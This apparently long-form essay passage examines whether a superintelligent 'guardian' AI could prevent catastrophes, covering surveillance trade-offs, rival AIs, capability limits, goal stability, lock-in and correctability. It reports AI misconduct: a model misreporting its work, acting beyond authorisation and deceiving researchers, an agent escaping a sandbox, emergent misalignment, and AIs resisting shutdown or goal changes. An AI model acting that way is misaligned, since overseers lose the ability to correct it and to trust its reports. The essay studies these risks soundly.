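- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set it off. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

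A guardian could deal with a Type 0 danger by checking the scientists' calculations and warning them. It could deal with most Type 2b dangers after the fact, since pollution builds up slowly and a few cheats would do little harm. Stopping Type 2a dangers requires power over governments, and stopping Type 1 dangers may require watching everyone.

To show what that could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. A guardian could do without the officers, so no human would need to see the recordings. But Bostrom thinks people who know they are being recorded might become more guarded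 and conventional. That could happen even if no human was watching.

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly disapproves of, but even that would require wide surveillance. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be 8,000 such people in the world, and a guardian would have to watch many other people to find them.

### Objections to the hypothesis

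Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question. It is also hard to test because it gives no date by which a black ball should appear. A century without one would not refute it, so a guardian could keep citing it indefinitely.

The urn is also misleading because an invention's danger can depend on what defences people already have. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

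A more serious objection is that these preventive measures could do more harm than the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He mostly sets these dangers aside and doesn't say whether surveillance would be worthwhile overall. But he counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, so by his own definition total surveillance could be a black ball.

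Surveillance might also anger people and so create more of the plotters it was meant to catch. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that these extra plotters would matter less than it seems. Suppose a new weapon could devastate civilisation if enough people used it, and the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Doubling or halving the number of malicious people would then raise or lower the chance of devastation by only log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Someone who fears a Type 1 weapon would probably accept that increase in risk, though it is real, in return for surveillance that worked.

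### An asteroid, an arsenal and a virus

| Threat | What the guardian must watch | Force it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | The sky, and any machine that can move an asteroid | A push on a rock |
| Nuclear arsenal | Nine governments' weapons, and plants that could make the material for more | Enough to defeat the best-armed states |
| Laboratory-made pathogen | Laboratories and their suppliers, or perhaps everyone | Little against any one group, but available everywhere at once |

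Deflecting an asteroid would itself hardly affect anyone's freedom. If the guardian changed the asteroid's speed by two centimetres per second ten years before impact, the asteroid would shift by about 6,300 kilometres, roughly the radius of the Earth. But Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The guardian would therefore have to keep everybody else from having machines that can deflect asteroids, which could mean inspecting spacecraft.

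Nuclear weapons require more watching, but of relatively few places, because the material is so hard to make. Bostrom suggests that a world authority could order states to dismantle all their weapons, then inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. A guardian could instead leave the weapons alone and disable missiles only if somebody launched them. It would need overwhelming force in either case. Missile submarines discourage a first strike because the enemy cannot find them all, so if a guardian tracked every submarine, a leak of their locations could start the war the guardian was trying to prevent.

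The virus is the hardest of these threats to watch for. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Governments could start by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine, and by checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. These measures would leave most of the population unwatched, but only while making the agent required scarce equipment. If people could make it in an ordinary kitchen, the guardian would have to monitor private homes.

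One unwatched country would be enough for the plot to succeed. Bostrom therefore compares a state that refused surveillance on constitutional privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. A guardian that agreed with him would have to override that state's constitution, even if every voter there supported it.

### Eight hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a guardian screens all eight billion people every day for signs that they are preparing a catastrophe, and it wrongly flags only one innocent person in ten million. This would produce

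8,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800 wrongful alarms a day,

or about 292,000 a year. If the errors were random, about one person in 340 would experience a false alarm in an 80-year life. In practice they would probably fall mostly on people who do unusual things for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers.

Suppose there is also one real plotter a week, and the guardian catches every one. It would flag about 5,600 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the guardian could wrongly flag only about one person in 560 million each day. If there were only one real plotter a year, that rate would have to be about 50 times lower.

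The guardian could screen fewer people, recheck each alarm or respond more gently. The table shows the total time innocent people would lose each year if the guardian spent ten minutes questioning each person it flagged, or instead detained them for a week. Two million is an invented figure for the number of specialists who can get hold of dangerous biological materials.

| Who the guardian screens each day | False alarms a year | Ten minutes' questioning | A week's detention |
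|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 292,000 | 5.6 years | 5,600 years |
| Everyone, with a second check that clears 99 per cent of innocent people | 2,920 | 20 days | 56 years |
| Two million specialists | 73 | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| Two million specialists, with 100 times as many errors per person | 7,300 | 51 days | 140 years |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it because, compared with bakers, people who handle viruses every day look more like plotters. The second check would also help less than it does in the table if it relied on the same evidence as the first.

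Milder responses would greatly reduce the harm done by the guardian's mistakes. If it killed everyone it flagged, its mistakes would cause two million deaths in less than seven years, enough to count as a catastrophe by its own threshold. If it only questioned them, most people would never hear of anyone it had questioned.

A guardian that watches less may have to use more force, because it may discover plots later. With six months' warning it can ask what the equipment is for, but it may have to break down the door if it learns of the plot only an hour before the release. People who want little surveillance and little force would have to accept that the guardian will miss some plots, or find another way to make those plots less deadly.

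### Rival AIs and the ceiling on technology

A guardian would have reason to act against rival AIs on much weaker evidence than it would need to act to prevent a war. It could still prevent later wars after failing to prevent one, but a single rival it failed to stop might leave it permanently unable to stop anything. Because rivals would also threaten the guardian's own power, people would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting them or itself.

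A rival AI would also be made from ordinary ingredients. Hospitals, cars and phones all use computer chips, whereas few people have an innocent use for plutonium. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, identify chip factories as the scarcest ingredient, with only about 200 in the world at that time. Closing them would stop the supply of new computers, but the world might already have enough chips to build a dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues think an agency able to enforce a global ban would amount to a world government designed to contain AI, with the authority to use cyber weapons and possibly nuclear ones.

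Limits on chips would also weaken as researchers learned to do more with each chip. If the computing power needed to build a rival halved every year, a computer 1,000 times too weak today would be strong enough in ten years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks more efficient use of computing power is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The guardian would have to keep tightening its limits on chips until they covered household devices, or restrict research into better methods, much of which people can do with a pen and paper.

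The superintelligence might also have to restrict human enhancement, because people with much better minds could design a rival or become one. Nielsen notes that brain implants and other ways to raise intelligence might help people resist a rogue AI but could also create new opportunities for misuse. Some other fields of research might be too dangerous to leave open. If somebody found an easy way to make tiny machines that copied themselves until they had consumed everything around them, the only defence might be to suppress the science that made them possible.

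People might never learn why the guardian had banned a line of research. Bostrom describes the dilemma of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and wanted other scientists to keep quiet about it. He would persuade few of them without explaining the danger, but explaining it would spread the idea. A guardian would have the same problem with every ban, so scientists would have to take its word that the research was dangerous.

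Together these limits would put a lasting ceiling on technology. The ceiling could be far above today's level, and many people might never notice it. But if it were low enough to stop nearly all invention, the guardian would itself cause a disaster. Bostrom thinks ending technological development would be an existential catastrophe.

A guardian that kept improving itself could gradually raise the ceiling on everyone else's capabilities, because it needs only to stay ahead of them. However, its goals might change as it improved, which is why Goertzel gave the AI Nanny an inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. People would also have to keep trusting a mind that was no longer the one its builders tested. If the guardian stayed the same, it would have to hold everyone else below a fixed level forever.

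### Several AIs, or better defences

The world could have many AIs that police one another instead of a single enforcer. Turchin and colleagues describe a net of AIs, balanced so that together they can stop any one from taking over. This would avoid the danger of a single faulty guardian ruining everything. It would not reduce surveillance much, since the AIs would have to look for plots by humans as well as by one another. The AIs might also fight. If one found a way to disable the others by striking first, the world would have a Type 2a vulnerability with AIs in place of nuclear states.

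Turchin and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligence might be so good at negotiating that it could settle everyone's conflicts. A guardian might then need much less force to prevent wars, although it would help shape the terms of every settlement. Negotiation would not stop a small group that wanted to kill everybody and had no demands.

Defensive technology could do more against such a group. Suppose each person who catches an engineered virus infects three others on average. If better ventilation, air filters and masks prevent 70 per cent of those infections, each case leads to only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 more. An outbreak that starts with 100 people would then end after about

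100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 cases.

Nobody would have to search any laboratory, including the plotters'. Governments could install the filters without a superintelligence, though a guardian could supply better ones on request. Filters seem the most attractive alternative wherever they work, because they protect people from plots that surveillance misses.

Defence will not work everywhere. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, the same measures would only reduce that to an average of 4.5, and the outbreak would keep growing until people became immune or changed their behaviour. Bostrom warns that for some technologies attack may never lose its advantage over defence. The case for wide surveillance depends largely on how many such technologies there are, which nobody knows.

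### Agreements to limit AI

Humans could also agree not to build AIs so powerful that only another superintelligence could restrain them. In late 2026 two leading AI companies began discussing how to measure such a limit.

*People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. A guardian that people could neither monitor nor overrule would presumably exceed that limit.

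Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own results. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

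loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better. The METR commenter Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone, because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair description as it stands. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, and OpenAI itself decided to stop work on its strongest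 models for a time.

Inspectors would need a common test to verify a limit on perplexity. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities would be e² and e¹, or about 7.4 and 2.7. The inspectors would have to measure loss per character, on text that no company had trained its models on. They would also have to know about every large training run, or a company could submit a weaker model and keep its best one secret. They would also need an agreed test of whether people can still monitor a model, one that works even when the model is trying to mislead them.

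Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The loss score does not depend on this stage, so a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable.

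This loophole seems to rule out using perplexity alone, but not using it as one measure among several. A limit that closed the loophole would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to test finished models on difficult work, with the tools and computing power a determined user would have, and make sure that neither the company nor the model was hiding what the model could do. Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. To check that, inspectors would need records of which people or AI systems were proposing, running and approving experiments inside each company. Such inspections would be intrusive, but as long as only a few companies could build such models, they would fall on those companies rather than on eight billion people.

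## Would the commitment last?

An agreement to limit AI lasts only as long as the companies and governments that signed it want it to. A guardian might keep its word for much longer, since it would not grow old, face elections or answer to shareholders. But even a guardian that held back for its first decade could be running people's lives within a century.

A guardian that at first leaves people alone could become intrusive in three ways. Its goals might change, so that it no longer cared about leaving people alone. It might keep the same goals but interpret them differently, for example by deciding that a deep recession counts as a catastrophe. Or the world might become more dangerous, so that the same goals, interpreted the same way, required more and more intervention. Good engineering might keep the goals from changing, but even a flawless guardian could become intrusive if the danger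 grew.

### Why an AI might keep its goals

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the best-known reason to expect an AI's goals to stay stable. An AI judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan to change them. Suppose a guardian gives a future up to 60 points for people's self-government and up to 40 for their safety. If it keeps these goals, it expects to hold back, lose a little safety and score 90. If it rewrote itself to value only safety, it would then take control of everything. That outcome would be perfect by its new goals but would score only 40 by its current ones, so the guardian refuses the change.

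More generally, let U be the AI's present goal, written as a score for each outcome, and let a(U) be the course of action that scores best under U. Then for any other goal V,

U(a(U)) ≥ U(a(V))

because nothing can score higher under U than the action that is best under U.

An AI would also have to protect its goals from other people. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an AI that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The talk also lists three exceptions, where an AI might do better by changing its goals:

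- Its goal refers to itself, for example if it wants its own stored goal to have the value zero.
- Its goal takes up so much storage that deleting parts it never expects to use is worthwhile.
- It is in a conflict and can deter its opponent by giving itself a real desire for revenge, then revealing it.

Omohundro regards these cases as odd, but a guardian could easily face the last one. If it found a rival AI it could not quickly defeat, it might have good reason to acquire a desire to retaliate, and that desire might outlast the rival.

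The argument applies only to changes that an AI chooses to make to its goals. It doesn't rule out sabotage, or engineers altering the goals by accident during further training. It also applies equally to bad goals, so a guardian whose builders mistakenly gave it the wrong goals would protect those goals too.

### Goertzel's use of the argument, and his doubts

Critics asked Goertzel why the AI Nanny would not decide to become a dictator. He replied by asking what would make it want to. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them.

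Omohundro's talk casts doubt on whether the Nanny's inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence would last. If an AI could achieve more by improving itself, it would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. Even if its designers made it feel sick at the thought of altering its own code, it could build other AIs to do the forbidden thinking. An AI Nanny with orders to abolish disease and scarcity would have many reasons to do this, and the new AIs might have slightly different goals.

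Goertzel rejected Omohundro's wider claim that AIs of almost any design would seek resources and power. He thought the argument was mainly evolutionary, so it would apply to AIs competing with rough equals but not to a Nanny that had none. This reply does not answer the argument about goals, because a guardian alone in the world would still judge any change by the goals it already had. Omohundro also argues that competitors can punish only the weaknesses they are exploiting now, whereas an AI that examines itself has reason to fix weaknesses nobody has exploited yet.

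Goertzel (2015) raised a better objection in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. In a struggle between AIs, those willing to build any kind of successor would probably beat those that insisted on passing on their goals. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for an AI's successor, and only 50 would keep the guardian's goals. The guardian must choose the best of those 50, while a rival can choose the best of all 1,000. If keeping the goals has no bearing on a design's strength, the rival's choice has a 95 per cent chance of being stronger.

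A guardian with fixed goals is therefore secure only while it has no serious rivals, which gives it another reason to suppress them early. Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and rewrites itself freely will probably end up with different ones. If so, the guardian has to choose between keeping its goals and rewriting itself freely enough to stay ahead of rivals.

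Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone can guarantee how a mind far more intelligent than ours will behave. They would settle for improving the odds that it behaves well, for instance by keeping early self-improvement slow and closely involving people in it. Good odds may not be enough for a guardian meant to last for centuries.

### Small yearly risks

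If a commitment has the same chance p of failing each year, its chance of failing within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the commitment had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of it failing at some point would be about 18 per cent over the 200 years that Goertzel planned for, and 99.995 per cent over 10,000 years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Over 200 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
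|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 87% | Virtually certain | Virtually certain |
| 0.1 per cent | 18% | 99.995% | Virtually certain |
| One in 100,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| One in ten million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

This is a strong argument for an end date. A guardian that retires after 200 years could be fairly unreliable by engineering standards and still probably keep its commitment, while Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which never retires, would have to be almost perfect.

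The table assumes that people know the yearly chance of failure, but they would not. Suppose a guardian is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of failing, or faulty, with a 0.2 per cent chance of failing each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of failure within 200 years barely changes, at about 16 per cent. But the chance that the guardian lasts 10,000 years is now about one in two instead of one in 22,000, because a sound guardian would last indefinitely. How long a guardian is likely to last therefore depends mostly on the chance that its builders got it completely right.

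Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve detailed values perfectly and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors want different things, but an AI can store its values as digital data, keep copies in many places, and use them to correct errors.

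Keeping several copies of the guardian's values is very effective against random errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and the guardian repairs them all every year by majority vote. With one copy, the values would probably not survive a century. With eleven, six would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that in any given year is about one in two billion.

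According to Finnveden and colleagues, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt such an institution. A guardian's job is to prevent worldwide catastrophes, and it would also block any rival strong enough to defeat it. It would therefore be unusually effective at causing lock-in, even if its founders only wanted to keep people safe.

This argument is about technical feasibility. It depends on engineers being able to give an AI the values they intend, because making eleven perfect copies of a badly written goal does not correct it.

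### Do today's models keep to their limits?

Evidence from existing models covers hours or months, not centuries. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave each AI agent a goal, then put it in situations that favoured a competing one. The best agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. But every model they tested drifted to some extent.

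Further training can also undo limits that it was never meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave harmful answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions. A guardian would have to keep learning for as long as it worked, and any new training might have similar side effects.

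In 2026 OpenAI's models got better at keeping to their limits and then got worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because of safety concerns. That report, Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), describes the model as better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead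 without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. That account is also based on press reports, but OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

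Going beyond what the user has authorised is probably the closest thing in today's models to a guardian breaking its promise not to interfere. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a more capable version may not inherit the restraint of the one before, which matters for any guardian that upgrades itself. It does not show that a running system drifts, because it was a new version with its own training. OpenAI noticed the problem because it compared the two versions, and it was able to withhold the worse one, but a guardian might be the only one able to compare its own old and new versions.

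Good test results may also mislead. OpenAI acknowledges that its models' awareness of being tested limits what GPT-6 Astra's alignment results can show. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on such tests while its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, becomes harder to monitor.

Bostrom fears what he calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel sees no reason to think this especially likely, and suggests studying it in AIs less capable than people. Such experiments could reveal the conditions that encourage betrayal, but not how an AI would behave once nobody could stop it, because people could still stop a weak AI.

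### The same words with a new meaning

A guardian could keep its goals perfectly and still come to apply them in ways its founders never intended. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1942, with that wording unchanged, the Supreme Court held that the power covered wheat that Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown beyond his quota to use on his own farm. The judges reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would together affect the national market.

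A guardian could reason in the same way. One student who learns how to modify viruses is no danger to the world, but if ten million learn, one of them might be. The guardian could conclude that "preventing catastrophe" includes deciding what universities teach.

Goertzel calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution. The AI Nanny must stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but he concedes that it might misread that instruction too. He wants people to find out how it behaves in practice before giving it much power.

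The guardian could also store a copy of itself from its first day and ask it about difficult cases. A copy made in 2040 would understand the words as the founders did. But if it were asked in 2240 about people who had merged their minds, somebody would first have to explain two centuries of history to it. If the guardian did this, its explanation might determine the answer.

A list of worked examples would probably help more. The founders could record what the guardian should do in cases like the asteroid, the civil war and the child refused treatment, and require it to publish a comparison with the nearest example whenever it acts. People could then at least see how far its actions had departed from what the founders intended.

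### Risks just below the threshold

Suppose a guardian ignores any risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent a year, and the actual risk is 0.9 per cent every year. It never acts, and the chance of a catastrophe within a century is

1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60 per cent.

The guardian would be following its rule exactly, but few people would feel protected. To keep the risk over a century below 1 per cent, it would have to lower its threshold 100-fold and act on yearly risks of about 0.01 per cent. If it planned for 10,000 years, the threshold would have to be about one in a million a year.

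The same thing happens when several dangers exist at once. A guardian that judged each danger separately would ignore ten independent risks of 0.9 per cent a year, because each is below the threshold, even though the chance of at least one happening is about 8.6 per cent a year.

A lower threshold means acting earlier. The guardian can wait until a group has made a virus if it only acts when the chance of release is one in two. If it acts at one in 10,000, it may have to step in when somebody orders the equipment, or when a student chooses a course. Nearly everyone it stops at that stage is innocent, and finding them takes far more surveillance. Lowering the threshold can therefore expand the guardian's role from guarding laboratories to supervising education, even if its goals stay the same and it still interprets its commitment correctly.

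Park managers on Isle Royale faced similar pressure. They still believed in wilderness but could not accept the result of leaving it alone.

Whether a guardian gives in depends on why it holds back. If the 1 per cent threshold is only a convenient way to limit false alarms, a guardian that gets better at prediction will have good reason to lower it. If the guardian values people's independence for its own sake, it can accept some extra risk to preserve that independence. But the founders would have to decide how much risk to allow, and 60 per cent a century is surely too high.

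### Awadh

Awadh was a wealthy kingdom in northern India. By 1801 the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, kept troops there at the ruler's expense. That year the Company's governor-general, Richard Wellesley, pressed the ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, to sign a new treaty. Saadat Ali Khan gave up about half his territory and disbanded most of his army. In return, the Company promised to defend his remaining territory against foreign and domestic enemies. His own officials would go on governing it, but he had to protect his subjects' lives and property and follow the Company's advice.

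With British troops behind them, Awadh's rulers had little to fear from rebels or neighbours, and so less reason to govern well. British officials complained for decades about corrupt tax collectors and violent landowners. In 1847 another governor-general gave King Wajid Ali Shah two years to reform. William Sleeman, the Company's representative, toured the kingdom soon afterwards and reported widespread misrule, but opposed annexation. In February 1856 the Company told the king to sign away his government, and when he refused, it annexed Awadh on the grounds of misgovernment. The next year Awadh became a centre of the great rebellion against British rule.

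Greed explains much of this. The Company wanted land and taxes, and it had borrowed heavily from Awadh's rulers. Under Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who annexed Awadh, it also took several other states on different grounds, which suggests that misgovernment was partly a pretext. A guardian that needed no taxes would not have this motive, although Omohundro would expect it to want some resources, since they help with almost any goal.

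But greed was not the only reason. Mill, who had worked for the Company for 35 years, defended the annexation in his 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*. He argued that a protector whose troops keep a bad ruler safe from his own subjects becomes responsible for how that ruler treats them. A selfless guardian could reach the same conclusion. If it stopped every civil war, it would also protect every tyrant from rebellion, and it might then feel bound to supervise the governments it had made impossible to overthrow.

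The Company also judged for itself whether Awadh had kept its side of the treaty, and nobody could overrule it. A guardian would be in the same position, and even an honest one could make mistakes that nobody could correct.

British protection did not always lead to annexation. Hyderabad accepted it by a treaty of 1798, and its rulers were still in place when the British left India in 1947. But the annexation does suggest a safer promise, in which a guardian defends countries against foreign attack but doesn't defend governments against their own people. People could still rebel, but the guardian would also have to allow a civil war that kills a million.

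### A fixed rule, a budget or a vote

The founders might try to prevent this drift with a rule that the guardian cannot change. A fixed 1 per cent threshold would limit its actions, but people would have to accept the 60 per cent chance of catastrophe that might come with it. A guardian that badly wanted to intervene against a risk of 0.9 per cent might also find reasons to call it 1.1 per cent, which people would find hard to check. A rule against specific actions, such as entering a private home, is easier to check, but it would also protect a plotter making a virus in the kitchen.

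Another possibility is to limit the guardian to, say, ten interventions a century. If serious dangers arise at random, five times a century on average, it would need more than ten in only about 1.4 per cent of centuries. If new technology doubled the average to ten, that share would rise to about 42 per cent, and in those centuries the guardian could not prevent any disaster after the tenth intervention.

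A budget that limits the number of interventions also encourages large ones. A guardian with one intervention left might use it to install permanent surveillance, since that would count as a single act. Preventing this would require a budget based on how much each act restricts people, but how to measure impact is still an unsolved problem.

The guardian could instead ask voters for consent each time it needed a new power. But Saadat Ali Khan's consent to the East India Company in 1801 meant little, because its troops were already in his country. The guardian would have far more power over voters than the Company had over him.

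Even honest votes could steadily expand the guardian's powers, because people grant powers when they are frightened and seldom take them back when they feel safe. If voters granted four new powers a century and withdrew one, the guardian would have six more after 200 years.

An expiry date would help with this. If each new power ended after 20 years unless people voted to renew it, the guardian would lose the powers people no longer cared about. Expiry looks the most useful of these remedies because it makes restraint the default. But a power might lapse just before people needed it, and a guardian that wanted to keep a power could exaggerate the danger before the vote.

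### Who decides when people are ready?

Goertzel avoided part of this problem by having the AI Nanny hand over control to a more intelligent AI on a fixed date, whether or not people were ready. Handing control back to humans is harder, because somebody has to judge whether they can manage without a guardian.

The guardian would know the most, but it might never judge people ready to take over. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent under the guardian and would be 0.1 per cent under humans. Humans might accept a risk of 0.1 per cent, but a guardian told to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible would stay, because the risk would be ten times higher without it. The founders would need to set an absolute standard, such as a yearly risk below 0.2 per cent under humans, and make handing over one of the guardian's own goals. Omohundro's argument implies that without this goal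 the guardian would resist, as his chess-playing robot resists being unplugged because it could no longer play chess.

Humans could make the judgement themselves, but they would have little experience to base it on, and a trial period would provide less evidence than they might expect. After twenty years without a catastrophe, they could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 14 per cent. They would need about 300 safe years to show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1 per cent.

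People would learn faster from near misses and drills. The guardian could hand jobs back to people one at a time, perhaps starting with asteroids, since people would usually have years to correct a mistake. It could stage mock outbreaks and publish how well human agencies responded, and it could keep watching for a few decades after it stopped acting. People would not be fully independent during that time, but they would get practice, which Awadh's rulers had less and less of as the East India Company's control grew.

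A fixed date has one advantage over any test of readiness: everyone can tell when the date has arrived, while a guardian can misjudge or manipulate a test. The founders could combine the two by setting a date on which the guardian leaves unless a large majority of people ask it to stay.

### Correcting a guardian

Goertzel answered only "Oops" when asked what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw in the AI Nanny shortly after switching it on, too late to undo the mistake.

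People can still correct today's AI. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems and raised its alignment standards. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It could do this because the models ran on its own computers and had no way to refuse.

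A guardian that people could correct in this way would have to lack the tendency Omohundro describes. He writes that such tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to build an AI that lets people change its goals. But the resistance to change that makes an AI hard to correct would also make its commitment last. If people can rewrite the guardian's goals, the commitment depends on politics as well as engineering, and even a small chance each year that they change the goals for the worse would add up over the centuries.

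Secret control would be the worst form of correction. Critics worried that the AI Nanny's developers would build in a hidden command that made it obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected such a command existed might capture and torture them for the password. That is not very reassuring, since people might torture the developers even if none existed. His better suggestion is to develop the AI through an open, international and democratic process.

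Whether a correctable superintelligence can still guard humanity depends on who can correct it. If any six of ten governments can change its goals, it still protects the world from terrorists, a single aggressive state and an alliance of up to five of those governments, but it cannot protect anyone from six of them acting together. This protection is narrower than most of the proposals promise, but it covers most of the test cases.

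The founders could also set different rules for stopping the guardian and for rewriting it. They might let a few governments halt any single intervention immediately, but require broad agreement and a one-year delay for any change to its goals. A government planning a surprise attack could not then reprogram the guardian just before attacking, and people would have a year to notice a bad change and reverse it. The attacker could still misuse the power to halt interventions, so the founders would have to exempt some of them, such as disabling missiles already in flight.
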